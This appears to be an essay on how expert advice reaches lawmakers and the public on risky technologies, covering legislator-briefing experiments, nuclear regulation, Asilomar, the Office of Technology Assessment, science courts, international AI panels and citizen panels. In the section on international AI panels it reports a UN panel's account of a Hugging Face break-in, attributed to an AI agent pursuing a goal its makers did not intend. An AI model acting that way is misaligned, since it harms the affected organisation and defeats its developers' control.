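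Briefed members were less willing to support a bill that had contained an error, even though the sponsor had corrected the error after the briefings and before the floor debate. Perhaps they remembered the warning and missed the correction. Zelizer finds it reassuring that members took account of a bill's flaws, but this was only one bill, singled out afterwards, so the result is weak evidence either way. Still, experts who warn legislators about a fast-changing technology should probably expect to update them later.

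The briefings worked best on members who were already inclined to agree. Zelizer estimated each member's inclination from how often they had supported the sponsor's other bills. Briefings hardly affected members who had rarely done so, but raised cosponsorship from 5.1% to 10.7% among those with an average record. The published article, *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?* (Zelizer, 2018), concludes that information caused polarisation because it persuaded likely supporters but not likely opponents.

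Members also learned from one another. Using data from this experiment and a repeat the next year, Zelizer found that sharing an office with a briefed member had nearly 80% of the effect of a briefing, though only on bills that reached the floor. Legislators seem to ask colleagues when they are about to vote. In the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise*, Zelizer and the political scientist Christian Fong discuss how lawmakers follow better-informed colleagues. Legislators with scientific training may be especially useful to their colleagues. Rutgers' *Role of State Legislators with STEM Backgrounds in Advancing Evidence-Informed AI Legislation* (2024) cites earlier research in which they served as trusted sources for other members, and describes a plan to send them material on AI and track how they use it.

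In a third experiment, a caucus of new members from both parties discussed randomly chosen bills at its meetings. The discussions raised support for those bills, most among members of the party opposite the sponsor's. This pattern was the reverse of the one seen with the private briefings. Members normally supported the other party's bills less, even when their views were close to the sponsor's, and the discussions nearly removed that difference. Hearing colleagues from both parties discuss a bill may have reassured members in a way that a report could not.

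Veterans' bills were about as easy a test case as one can find in a legislature. None of the state's 579 registered lobbyists represented veterans, so Zelizer had little competition. Only one of the 16 bills received any votes against it, but just six reached the floor, mostly because of the cost of the others. Cosponsorship shows that a legislator is willing to support a bill in public, but a bill can gain many sponsors without becoming law.

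### Evidence that politicians don't want to hear

Zelizer measured what legislators did, while *The Democratic Dilemma among Elites* compares legislators' and the public's beliefs about how much various proposals would cost or save the government. The legislators' beliefs were inaccurate and biased, but became more accurate after the legislators saw expert research. Legislators largely resembled the public in how much they knew and learned.

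Nathan Lee found a similar willingness to learn in *Do Policy Makers Listen to Experts?* (2022), a national survey of US state and local policymakers. He showed them established expert findings on three policy debates, chosen so that some would suit Democrats and others Republicans. Policymakers moved their beliefs and policy preferences towards the evidence whether or not it suited their side.

In *The Role of Evidence in Politics*, Baekgaard, Christensen and colleagues (2019) report survey experiments in which 954 Danish politicians interpreted figures comparing public and private service providers. The politicians were more likely to misread the figures when the correct answer conflicted with their attitudes. Prior attitudes mattered more when the politicians received more evidence, perhaps because they then had more figures to choose from. The researchers had expected more evidence to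 overcome the bias.

The tasks differed enough to account for much of the disagreement. Lee told policymakers what experts had found, while the Danish politicians had to interpret the numbers themselves, which left more room for wishful thinking. Whether public or private providers do better is also one of the main disputes between left and right.

The two studies also measured different things, and a politician can learn from evidence while being biased in reading it. If one politician thinks a policy has a 20% chance of working and another thinks it has an 80% chance, the same favourable study might move them to 35% and 90%. Both would have moved towards the evidence, as Lee's policymakers did, but they would remain 55 points apart and probably still vote on opposite sides.

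### From belief to policy in Brazil

*How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) examined whether research information changes government action in 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. In one experiment, mayors and other officials were willing to pay to learn the results of policy evaluations, and they changed their beliefs after seeing the results. They valued larger studies more, as a statistician would advise.

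In the other experiment, researchers told some mayors about evidence that sending taxpayers reminder letters increases payment. This made their municipalities 10 percentage points more likely to adopt the policy. Of this group of studies, this experiment provides the strongest evidence about action because it measured what local governments did, rather than what officials answered in a survey or signed.

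| Study | Who received information | What the researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schiff and Schiff | US state legislative offices | Clicks and webinar sign-ups | Up 28% for expert information and 34% for narratives, relative to control |
| Lee | US state and local policymakers | Beliefs and preferences in a survey | Moved towards the evidence, welcome or not |
| Baekgaard and colleagues | Danish politicians | Correct reading of figures | Worse when the figures conflicted with their attitudes |
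| Zelizer | Members of one US state house | Cosponsorship | Rose from 8.1% to 13.5% |
| Hjort and colleagues | Brazilian mayors | Adoption of a policy | Up 10 percentage points |

The results in the last column can't be ranked against one another, because a 10-point rise in adoption is much harder to achieve than a 34% rise in clicks. The mayors also had an unusually easy decision. Reminder letters are cheap, bring in money and have few organised opponents. A mayor can usually send them without assembling a majority, whereas a legislator who is equally convinced of something has only one vote among many.

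### Which party cites science

*Partisan disparities in the use of science in policy* (Furnas, LaPira and Wang, 2025) traced references to scientific papers in documents from congressional committees and think tanks. Documents from Democratic-controlled committees were about 1.8 times as likely to cite research as those from Republican-controlled committees. Documents from left-leaning think tanks were about five times as likely to do so as those from right-leaning ones. The two sides also seldom cited the same papers.

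Citations are an imperfect measure of whether legislators listen to scientists, because a committee may add references to support a decision it has already made, and a legislator may act on a scientist's advice without citing anything. Ban and colleagues found that the share of invited witnesses from universities and think tanks did not depend on which party controlled the House. A scientist may therefore have about the same chance of testifying under either party, although Democrats will probably put more research in the written record.

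### Local officials before and after ChatGPT

The best evidence of how elected officials' views on AI changed comes from local government. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 524 county, city and township officials in spring 2022 and 504 a year later. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys.

| Opinion | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
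| The government should regulate AI (all) | 56% | 74% |
| The government should regulate AI (Democrats) | 75% | 84% |
| The government should regulate AI (Republicans) | 43% | 68% |
| AI's overall effect by 2100 will be positive | 37% | 22% |
| AI's overall effect by 2100 will be negative | 35% | 55% |

These are large changes for a single year, but the surveys can't separate the effect of warnings from that of ChatGPT itself. Officials weren't randomly assigned to hear about ChatGPT, and the year also brought heavy news coverage and the experts' letter calling for a pause. Some officials may have concluded from using a chatbot, without hearing from an expert, that the technology had become important.

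Democrats and Republicans had similar expectations about most of AI's effects but disagreed about what the government should do, so better technical information would not necessarily lead them to vote the same way. However, the gap between the parties' support for regulation narrowed from 32 points to 16, while support for it grew in both.

Across the two surveys, 52% of officials said they would not feel adequately informed if they had to make decisions about AI, and 30% said they would. Between a fifth and a quarter answered "don't know" to questions about AI's effect on bias, inequality and the chance of a war between great powers. Most still supported regulation. People can reasonably want rules for something they don't understand, but many of these officials would depend on somebody else to say what the rules should be.

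Most of these officials (57%) also thought they were unlikely to have to make AI policy in the next few years. But *How New Issues Become Polarized* reports that state legislators were already considering it, with over 150 pieces of legislation on AI and algorithms between 2019 and 2022. Legislators who have to vote on a bill, and are lobbied about it, may hold firmer opinions than local officials answering a survey.

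### Testimony about unprecedented AI risks

The findings on who testifies apply most directly to warnings about AI catastrophe, because the same committees choose the witnesses in much the same way. Specialists disagree about the risk of extinction, so a chair can find one who supports the view the chair wants to hear. The choice of witnesses can therefore determine what a committee takes to be expert opinion.

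The results of the email experiment probably apply here too, but only to how much attention legislators pay. The emails were about AI and went to real legislative offices, but in 2021 few of those offices had heard much about it. Now that AI is constantly in the news, one more email may have less effect. A vivid account of the break-in at Hugging Face would still probably get at least as much attention as a table of probabilities.

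There is much less reason to expect effects on action as large as those Zelizer and Hjort found. A legislator could check Zelizer's claims against the text of a bill, and a mayor could rely on trials of reminder letters, but no trial can show how often advanced AI permanently escapes human control. Limits on AI development would also have powerful opponents, unlike help for veterans. The direction of Zelizer's result is more likely to apply to AI than its size, and it suggests that a briefing on catastrophic risk would mostly strengthen the support of legislators who already leaned towards regulation.

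Danish politicians misread figures that conflicted with attitudes they already held. This finding may become more relevant to AI over time. In 2023, local officials of both parties still had similar expectations of AI, but if the parties take opposing positions on how dangerous it is, politicians will find it easy to explain away a probability of extinction, because the figure rests on judgement and specialists disagree about it.

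Some testimony about AI is closer to the kind that worked in these experiments. An expert might point out that a bill covers only AI systems sold to the public, so it would not apply to agents that a company runs internally. A legislator's staff can check this claim against the bill's text in an afternoon, whatever they think of the chance that AI will cause human extinction.

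## Expert bodies that advise or decide on technology

Legislative staff can't check a reactor design, so governments have often given such questions to standing bodies of experts. The journalist Walter Lippmann made the classic argument for relying on them in *Public Opinion* (1922) and *The Phantom Public* (1925). He argued that people act on the pictures of the world in their heads, which are crude because the world is too large and changes too fast for anyone to see much of it directly. He said he had never met anyone, from presidents to professors of political science, who came close to being the all-competent citizen that democratic theory assumed, and he did not think voters were stupid for falling short. He thought more schooling wouldn't fix this, because new problems arise faster than teachers can explain them.

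Lippmann wanted a bureau of experts attached to each federal department, with secure jobs, their own funds and the right to see the department's papers. They would report facts to officials and have no stake in what those officials decided. The philosopher John Dewey replied in 1927 that the person wearing a shoe knows best where it pinches, even if a shoemaker knows best how to mend it. On that view, experts who never hear from the public will solve the wrong problems.

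The philosopher Jason Brennan went further in *Against Democracy* (2016). He argues that a jury that convicts a defendant without listening to the evidence acts unjustly even if its verdict is correct, because people have a right not to lose their liberty or property through incompetent decisions. Elections also impose decisions by force, and most voters know little about policy because one vote almost never changes the result, so they have little reason to learn. Brennan concludes that if giving more power to knowledgeable citizens produced better government, justice would favour doing so. Among other reforms, he suggests a council, open to anyone who passes a demanding exam, that could veto laws but not make them.

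David Estlund, another philosopher, had already objected that knowing better doesn't give a person authority over others. A doctor may know what someone should eat but have no right to enforce that diet. Brennan can answer that majority rule also needs a justification. In the case of technology, it is harder for him to answer the practical objection that an exam in civics and economics wouldn't identify people who can judge reactors. The forecasting record also shows that even specialists are often poor judges of where their own technology will lead. By Brennan's own principle, a body with power over reactors owes the public evidence that it makes decisions competently, and its members' degrees are only a small part of that evidence.

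Lippmann's argument supports bodies that advise and leave decisions to others. Brennan's could support bodies whose decisions bind everyone, such as a commission that licenses reactors. Some professions also make rules for themselves and enforce them more through funding and reputation than through law.

### The Atomic Energy Commission

Congress created the US Atomic Energy Commission in 1946, and in 1954 gave it the conflicting duties of encouraging private companies to build nuclear power stations and protecting the public from the stations' hazards. In 1957 the Commission published an estimate that a severe accident could kill 3,400 people. An update in the mid-1960s found that the larger reactors then on order could do far more damage, but the Commission withheld the update from the public until 1973. At hearings on emergency cooling systems that began in 1972, several of the Commission's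 specialists said they doubted that its safety rules were adequate. Congress abolished the Commission in 1974 and gave licensing to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which had no duty to promote the industry.

Before it closed, the Atomic Energy Commission hired Norman Rasmussen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to lead the Reactor Safety Study. His team combined fault trees with event trees, which begin with one failure and branch at each safeguard depending on whether it works. Suppose a pipe breaks once in 1,000 years of operation, and the emergency cooling fails once in 1,000 times a reactor needs it. If the two failures are independent, they happen together once in a million years. But if a single event causes both once in 10,000 years, the true rate is about a hundred times higher. In March 1975 a worker checking for air leaks with a candle at the Browns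 Ferry plant in Alabama started a fire that disabled several safety systems at once.

The final study appeared that October. It estimated that a reactor core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation, and its summary compared the danger from 100 reactors to that from meteorites. After complaints from Congress, the new regulator asked the physicist Harold Lewis to lead a review. His group reported in 1978 that the method was sound and that regulators should use it more. But the group also found the margins of error too narrow, could not tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low, and called the summary a poor guide to the study's contents. The regulator withdrew its endorsement of the summary in January 1979.

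Two months later came the accident at Three Mile Island. American commercial reactors had by then run for roughly 450 reactor-years in total. At one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of at least one by that date was

1 − e^(−450/20,000) ≈ 2%.

If the true rate had been ten times higher, the chance of one partial meltdown would have been about 20%, roughly nine times the chance at the published rate. The meltdown is therefore fairly strong evidence that the published figure was too low, though it doesn't show by how much.

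The study was more accurate about the kind of accident to expect. It had found that small leaks and operators' mistakes were more likely to cause a meltdown than the huge pipe breaks that regulators concentrated on. At Three Mile Island, a small valve stuck open, and operators who misread the situation cut back the emergency cooling. Much the same thing had happened at an Ohio plant in 1977, without serious damage. Engineers at the company that built both reactors had urged it to send operators clearer instructions, but the operators never received them. A presidential commission under the mathematician John Kemeny found that the regulator had sometimes put the industry's convenience ahead of safety, even though the regulator no longer had a duty to promote nuclear power.

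This history is good evidence against letting one body both promote and regulate a technology. It is weaker evidence against giving experts power, because experts also exposed the problems, including the engineers who testified about emergency cooling and the physicists on Lewis's panel. They were able to do so because people outside the agency had made it answer questions.

### Asilomar

Molecular biologists tried to control recombinant DNA technology themselves before anyone had been hurt. By the early 1970s they could join DNA from different species and grow it in bacteria, and some feared that a harmless gut bacterium might pick up a cancer gene and spread. In July 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg publicly asked colleagues everywhere to postpone experiments that would give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and experiments that would put DNA from animal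 viruses into bacteria. Researchers seem to have complied.

In February 1975, about 140 people, mostly biologists, met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to decide what should replace the pause. They agreed to match precautions to the estimated danger of each experiment. Riskier work would need both sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. They ruled out a few experiments, such as copying genes from the most dangerous germs. The US National Institutes of Health turned these ideas into detailed guidelines in 1976. The guidelines applied only to laboratories the agency funded, but most academic biologists in the country worked in one.

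The organisers limited the agenda to laboratory safety. They left out biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes, partly because they doubted that participants could agree on anything if those topics came up. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that scientists were making public policy in private. In 1976 the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, had residents review the research Harvard wanted to do there.

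The accidents the scientists feared did not happen. Specialists in infectious disease, who had been scarce at Asilomar, met in 1977 and agreed that the planned experiments could not turn the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* into an epidemic germ. Government researchers then put DNA from a mouse virus into bacteria, and the bacteria were far less able to infect mice than the virus itself. The National Institutes of Health relaxed its rules from 1979, and no known epidemic has resulted from such work in the decades since.

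Precautions may have prevented some accidents, so the good record doesn't prove that the early fears were foolish. But the 1977 meeting suggests that the biologists at Asilomar overestimated the danger partly because they were experts on DNA and not on how diseases spread. They also left out biological weapons, the threat that proved real. At about the time of Asilomar, the Soviet Union was setting up a secret weapons programme that used genetic engineering to make germs resistant to antibiotics. Laboratory rules could not have stopped it, because a profession can restrain its own members when they share a goal and depend on the same funder, but it can't restrain a government that wants the dangerous result.

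### The Office of Technology Assessment

Congress set up the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to study the likely effects of technologies and give lawmakers advice that did not come from the president's agencies. A board of six senators and six representatives, divided equally between the parties, supervised the office and approved its studies, most of which committee chairs had requested.

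A small staff team then did the research over a year or two. For each study, the team recruited an advisory panel of outside specialists and representatives of groups with a stake in the outcome, such as companies, unions and environmental groups. The panel criticised drafts but did not have to agree with the result. The printed report listed the panel's members with a warning that they might not endorse it, and the staff took responsibility for the text. Reports set out several policy options and the probable effects of each, but did not recommend one. This left the choice to legislators and let members of both parties use the same report.

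The office produced about 750 studies, some of which seem to have influenced policy. In 1983 it found little evidence that lie detectors could reliably screen employees, and in 1988 Congress barred most private employers from using them that way. Congress might have passed the law anyway, since unions had opposed the tests for years.

After Republicans won both houses in 1994, they promised to cut Congress's own budget before cutting anyone else's. The Office of Technology Assessment cost about $22 million a year, and its critics said that its reports came too late for votes and that Congress could get the same advice elsewhere. Some conservatives had also distrusted it since 1984, when it published a paper by the physicist Ashton Carter on President Reagan's plan for a shield against nuclear missiles. Carter judged the chance of a near-perfect shield too remote to base policy on. The Defense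 Department asked the office to withdraw the paper, and it refused. Congress stopped its funding in 1995. The office's board had equal numbers from each party, but that did not protect it, perhaps because no voter or industry would miss it.

Congress never repealed the 1972 law, so it could reopen the office just by funding it. A House committee voted $6 million for this in 2019, but the final budget left it out. Congress instead expanded technology assessment at the Government Accountability Office, its auditor. In 2026 Tudor and the Federation of American Scientists were still campaigning to bring the office back.

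### A court for scientific facts

The Office of Technology Assessment described disagreements among experts without ruling on them. The physicist Arthur Kantrowitz had proposed an institution that would rule on them in 1967, and a presidential advisory group worked out the details of this "science court" in 1976. Each side in a dispute would appoint a scientist as its advocate, and the advocates would list the factual claims they thought important. Claims that both accepted would go straight into the record. The advocates would then argue over the rest and cross-examine each other before a panel of judges, all scientists from neighbouring fields with no stake in the case. The judges would publish what they thought was true and how sure they were, but would say nothing about policy.

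Kantrowitz's design deals with several of the problems Goldman described for novices choosing between experts. Both sides have to be present, and the listeners know enough to notice a bad answer. The design could also reduce false balance, because a side with little evidence would lose in public.

The main objection is that facts and values do not separate as cleanly as the design needs. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists make a value judgement whenever they accept a hypothesis, because they have to decide how much evidence is enough. Suppose a judge thinks a chemical is harmful with probability *p*. Let *L* be the cost of wrongly calling it safe and *C* the cost of wrongly calling it dangerous. Calling it dangerous does less expected damage if

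*pL* > (1 − *p*)*C*, which means *p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*).

A judge who thinks missing a danger is as bad as raising a false alarm will call a chemical dangerous only if the probability that it is dangerous is above 50%. A judge who thinks missing a danger is nine times as bad as a false alarm will call it dangerous if the probability is above 10%. If both put the probability at 20%, they will give opposite rulings on the same evidence, and a reader could mistake their difference in values for a scientific dispute.

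Richard Jeffrey, a philosopher of probability, replied in 1956 that scientists need not accept hypotheses. They can report the 20% and let others choose the threshold. Science court judges could do the same, which would be more useful to a legislator than a verdict of "safe". Someone must still decide which question the court will hear. In the late 1970s Minnesota's governor proposed a science court on whether a high-voltage power line would harm people living near it. Farmers who opposed the line also wanted to argue about whether the state needed it and why it had to cross their land. The parties never agreed on terms, and the hearing did not take place.

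### International panels on AI

Governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park asked for a shared scientific account of AI's dangers. This led to the *International AI Safety Report*, whose second edition Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published in February. Like the Office of Technology Assessment, it makes no policy recommendations. Over 30 countries and international organisations nominate an advisory panel, but the panel only comments on drafts, and the chair, Yoshua Bengio, makes the final decisions. Under the rules for the first report, set out in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), he chose the writers and settled disagreements. Under those rules, panel members who still objected could have their views printed in a footnote or appendix.

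The writers include Sayash Kapoor, and the senior advisers include Arvind Narayanan. Both are computer scientists who argue that AI is a normal technology, which may reassure readers who distrust this arrangement because they think Bengio is too worried about AI. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft also reviewed the draft. These companies know things about their systems that outsiders don't, but they also have a reason to want mild wording.

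The second edition covers only risks that arise at the frontier of AI's abilities. It leaves bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, which the first edition included, to other bodies. This division is sensible, but as at Asilomar, the choice of agenda affects what legislators will worry about. A yearly report also goes out of date quickly. According to the February edition, AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person half an hour, and by December the best models often finished tasks that take a skilled person a day.

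The United Nations has a separate panel of 40 experts on the impact of AI. Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), anyone can apply. The Secretary-General recommends the members and the Assembly appoints them for three years, with at most two from any country or employer. Candidates must disclose conflicts of interest, and the panel may not prescribe policy. The Assembly approved the members by 117 votes to 2 in February 2026, according to the Associated Press' *UN approves science panel on AI impact*. The United States voted against, calling the panel an overreach and objecting to how the UN had chosen its members.

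The resolution contains no rule for recording dissent. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) had suggested notes of dissenting opinion, and votes by a two-thirds majority where consensus failed. Governments adopted a vague text because they could not agree on a fuller one, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. On climate change, governments review drafts and approve the summary, which makes it hard for them to disown the result, but each round takes six or seven years. The AI panel reports every year, without involving governments in the drafting. Four of its 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest*, alleged that the panel also has close ties to donors who helped finance AI companies it has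 assessed.

In July the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its *Preliminary Report*, which warned that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing abilities. Bengio co-chairs this panel too, so agreement between the two reports is not independent confirmation.

The first short brief from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), shows how hard it is to describe an event without taking a side. The panel wrote that the Hugging Face break-in required an AI system with a goal its makers did not intend, the ability to pursue that goal, and surroundings that allowed it. The panel acknowledged that basic cybersecurity had been neglected, but was more concerned that current training can give agents goals of their own. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson replied in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment.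 We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* (2026) that this account makes a company's failure look like a technical mystery and draws attention away from legal liability.

Both accounts could be true. If the break-in needed all three conditions, removing any one would have prevented it, and calling one of them *the* problem is partly a judgement about who should have acted. A science court could establish that all three were present and still not settle the argument. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, makes a similar complaint about the July report. Its definition of AI leaves out the people who build it, and he argues that the attempt to sound neutral was political.

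The panel has won attention, presenting its report to governments in Geneva and releasing its brief as world leaders gathered in New York. Evidence that either panel has changed a law is much harder to find. Bengio and colleagues note that 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025 and that a few jurisdictions have begun to make some safety practices compulsory, but this doesn't show that their report caused these changes. Political support is also uncertain. On 25 November 2026 a UN committee approved a Russian draft on AI governance, which also dealt with support for the panel, by only 79 votes to 57 (EconoTimes, *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote*, 2026). Many of the objections concerned procedure or the draft's wording, so the 57 votes were not votes against the panel. Its next annual report is due for a meeting in May 2027.

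### Scientists in congressional offices

Some scientists advise a single legislator. The American Association for the Advancement of Science places researchers in congressional offices as fellows, usually for a year. In 2023 it quickly recruited six AI specialists, including Kiri Wagstaff, a computer scientist who had worked on Mars rovers. Wagstaff (2025) recalls in *What I Learned as an AI Advisor in the U.S. Congress* that she interviewed in mid-August and flew to Washington two weeks later to work for Senator Mark Kelly. She analysed bills, met companies and constituents, and trained the staff to use AI.

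A fellow can answer a question the same afternoon, which the Office of Technology Assessment seldom could. But the advice is private, so other experts can't correct it and nobody outside the legislator's office learns of any dissent. Funding is another concern, since *Politico* reported in December 2023 that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and other technology companies had helped pay for the group of six. The funding doesn't show that the fellows favoured the companies, but a legislator would want to know about it, as with a witness at a hearing.

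Wagstaff's main project as a fellow was a bill to teach the public what AI can and cannot do. She had to find a Republican to lead it with Kelly, and one office she approached asked whether it could cost nothing. Kelly and Senator Mike Rounds introduced the bill in July 2024. In May 2025 four senators combined it with a similar bill. The new version kept the public campaign but dropped the national strategy and provided no money. Most experts don't get their ideas into a bill, as Wagstaff did, but neither version became law.

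Wagstaff (2026) said in *What I Learned Serving as an AI Fellow in the U.S. Congress* that, as of February 2026, the United States still had almost no federal regulation of AI. She also said Congress was eager for technical expertise, with about 90 openings for the association's 36 congressional fellows.

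## Citizen panels and public debates on technology

John Dewey agreed with Lippmann that most people could not investigate policy for themselves. In *The Public and Its Problems* (1927), he wrote that they needed only to judge how other people's knowledge bore on the public's common concerns. He also warned that a class of experts left in charge would come to serve its own interests. He thought much of the value of voting came from the discussion that must come before it.

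People can also claim a say because they will bear the risk, whether or not they would decide well. A surgeon who is right about an operation still needs the patient's consent. The political theorist Hélène Landemore makes this argument about AI in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*. In July 2026 more than 200 economists and AI researchers called on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to act on AI. Landemore objects that their statement mentioned society only as a beneficiary. Cremer and Kemp (2024) make a similar complaint in *Democratising Risk*, arguing that most people who study existential risk define it by values that few others share.

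A country can't exempt individual citizens from the risks of AI the way a patient can refuse an operation, so each person can have a say but not a veto. Since an AI catastrophe could kill people everywhere, the argument also entitles Kenyans and Peruvians to a say, which American elections can't give them.

### When a crowd judges well

Landemore has also argued, in *Democratic Reason* (2012), that large and varied groups often judge better than small groups of experts. Part of her case is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose an odd number of voters, n, choose between two answers, one of them correct. If each voter is right with probability p, independently of the others, the probability that the majority is right is

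P = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed from k = (n + 1)/2 to n,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k voters out of n. With 101 voters who are each right 55% of the time, the majority is right about 84% of the time. With 1,001 such voters, it is right 99.9% of the time. But if each voter is right only 45% of the time, a majority of 101 is right about 16% of the time, and adding voters makes it worse.

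Real voters are not independent, because they read the same newspapers and hear the same witnesses. Suppose all 101 read one briefing, which has an 80% chance of being sound and a 20% chance of being misleading. Each voter is right 60% of the time after a sound briefing and 35% of the time after a misleading one, so the average is still 55%. The majority is now right with probability

0.8 × 0.98 + 0.2 × 0.001 ≈ 78%.

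That is only slightly below 84%, but adding a million voters could not raise it above 80%, because that is the chance that the briefing is sound. An organiser who wants a reliable verdict may therefore gain more from a second, independent briefing than from a larger panel.

Panel members can share an error before anyone briefs them. In the 1978 study of causes of death, the large majority of students were wrong about whether strokes or accidents kill more people, so a vote among 101 of them would almost certainly have produced the wrong answer. The same students were usually right about other pairs of causes. A legislator can't use Condorcet's theorem to tell in advance whether most members of a panel are likely to be right about a given question.

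Landemore also argues that variety itself helps. She draws on a computer model by Lu Hong and Scott Page (2004), in which groups of varied problem-solvers beat groups of the best individuals, because the best individuals searched for solutions in similar ways and got stuck in the same places. The mathematician Abigail Thompson objected in 2014 that the conclusion of the theorem accompanying the model came almost entirely from its assumptions. The model also concerned problems with a correct solution, and the question of how much risk to accept may not have one. Still, engineers with the same training probably overlook some of the same things, and an outsider can help if she knows something they don't.

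### Sheep farmers after Chernobyl

In May 1986 rain washed radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl nuclear accident onto the hills of Cumbria, in north-west England. The next month the government banned Cumbrian hill farmers from moving or slaughtering their sheep, and said the ban would last about three weeks. Its scientists had based that estimate on what they knew of lowland clay soils, which bind caesium and keep it from plants. In the acid, peaty soil of the hills, caesium stayed available to the grass that the sheep ate. Some farms remained under restrictions until 2012.

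The sociologist Brian Wynne interviewed the farmers and found they knew things the scientists needed to know. For one experiment, scientists penned sheep on plots treated with bentonite, a mineral that binds caesium. The farmers warned that sheep accustomed to roaming the open hills would lose condition in pens, which would spoil the results. The scientists later abandoned the trial for much the same reason. Officials suggested keeping lambs longer in the valleys, where the grass was less contaminated, but the farmers knew this would use up grass they needed later in the year.

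Many farmers suspected that some of the caesium came from the nearby Sellafield nuclear complex, where there had been a serious reactor fire in 1957. Scientists first told them that the caesium had the signature of Chernobyl. Later measurements indicated that only about half of it came from Chernobyl, and the rest from older sources, including weapons tests and the 1957 fire. The farmers had been partly right, but they could not have shown this without the scientists' instruments.

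Harry Collins and Robert Evans argued in 2002 that Wynne's study supports a narrower form of public participation in technical decisions than many readers had thought. The farmers were experts on hill sheep without certificates, and Collins and Evans thought the phrase "lay expertise" hid this. A Londoner who had never kept sheep had nothing to add to the bentonite trial. Collins and Evans wanted governments to include everyone with relevant experience when settling technical questions, and all citizens when making political choices. On their view, a nurse who works with a diagnostic AI system counts as an expert on how hospitals use it, but her experience gives her no special insight into whether the system could escape human control.

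Wynne answered that the experts had often already decided which question to ask. Scientists who ask only how much radiation a lamb contains leave out whether a farm can survive the ban, and a farmer doesn't need to be an expert to object to that. This is a good reason to let citizens help set the agenda, but Collins and Evans could accept it and still exclude the Londoner from the bentonite trial.

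### The Cambridge review board

Harvard University wanted to build a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for moderately hazardous recombinant DNA experiments, and some of its own scientists objected. In July 1976, a year after the Asilomar conference, the city council asked for a three-month pause in the riskier work, and later extended the pause. The city manager appointed a review board of eight residents, none of whom worked with recombinant DNA. They included a heating-oil dealer, a structural engineer, a doctor, a nun who worked at a hospital and a philosopher of science.

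The board met for more than 100 hours over about four months. Its members heard scientists from both sides, visited laboratories and questioned federal officials. At one session, they sat as a jury while supporters and opponents of the research cross-examined each other. The session resembled Kantrowitz's science court, except that laypeople were the judges.

In January 1977 the board unanimously recommended allowing the research under the federal guidelines, with extra conditions. Laboratories would have to train staff, monitor staff health and check experimental bacteria for unexpected resistance to antibiotics. A city committee would oversee the work. The board also urged Congress to cover private companies, which the guidelines left out. In February the council turned the recommendations into a local law, the first of its kind in the United States. The law evidently did not drive the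 industry away, since many biotechnology companies later moved to Cambridge.

Later events can't show how well the board estimated the danger, because such research caused no known epidemic in cities without a board either. The board's conditions are better evidence of its competence, because they were specific enough to enforce and several dealt with things that could go wrong in a laboratory regardless of the chance of an epidemic. The board also had advantages that few later panels have had, including a yes-or-no question, months to answer it, and a council with the power to act on the answer. But the city manager chose the members himself, and a manager who wanted a particular verdict could have picked people likely to reach it.

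### Denmark's consensus conferences

The Danish Board of Technology, which parliament created in the mid-1980s, made this kind of exercise routine. For each consensus conference, the board recruited about 15 laypeople, at first through newspaper advertisements and later through letters to randomly chosen addresses. It chose them from the volunteers so that the group varied in age, sex, education, occupation and region.

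The members spent two weekends learning about the subject, writing their own questions and helping to choose the experts who would answer them. They then spent three or four days in public questioning the experts and writing a report. The experts could correct factual mistakes in the report but could not change its conclusions. Letting the members write the questions and help choose the experts partly addresses the worry that a briefing could mislead them, though they still had to start from the board's introductory material.

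The first conference, in 1987, dealt with gene technology in industry and farming. The panel opposed genetic engineering of animals, and parliament left that work out of its first biotechnology research programme. In 1989 another panel advised against irradiating food, except for dried spices, and parliament largely agreed. Some politicians already held these views, so the panels may only have strengthened them. Like the Office of Technology Assessment, the board lost its government funding despite a good reputation. The funding ended in the early 2010s, and the board survived as a private foundation.

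### "GM Nation?"

Britain tried to involve far more people. In June and July 2003 an independent board ran a national debate on genetically modified crops, called "GM Nation?", for which the government paid about £500,000. Anyone could attend one of about 675 meetings or fill in a questionnaire. Of the nearly 37,000 people who returned the questionnaire, 54% never wanted to see GM crops grown in Britain and 86% were unhappy with the idea of eating GM food.

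People who choose to attend a debate on GM crops tend to have strong opinions about them, so independent evaluators also surveyed 1,363 members of the general public. Of these, 36% opposed GM food, 13% supported it and 39% neither supported nor opposed it. The survey and the debate asked different questions, so their figures aren't strictly comparable, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the open debate exaggerated how hostile the public was.

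The organisers had foreseen this problem, so they also recruited 77 people who were not active in the dispute. These people met in small groups twice, two weeks apart, and looked into the subject for themselves between meetings. They grew more worried about GM crops as they learned more, although they also became more willing to see benefits for medicine and poor countries. So the open meetings seem to have overstated the public's opposition but got its direction right. The result is also hard to reconcile with the deficit model, since studying the subject made these people more cautious.

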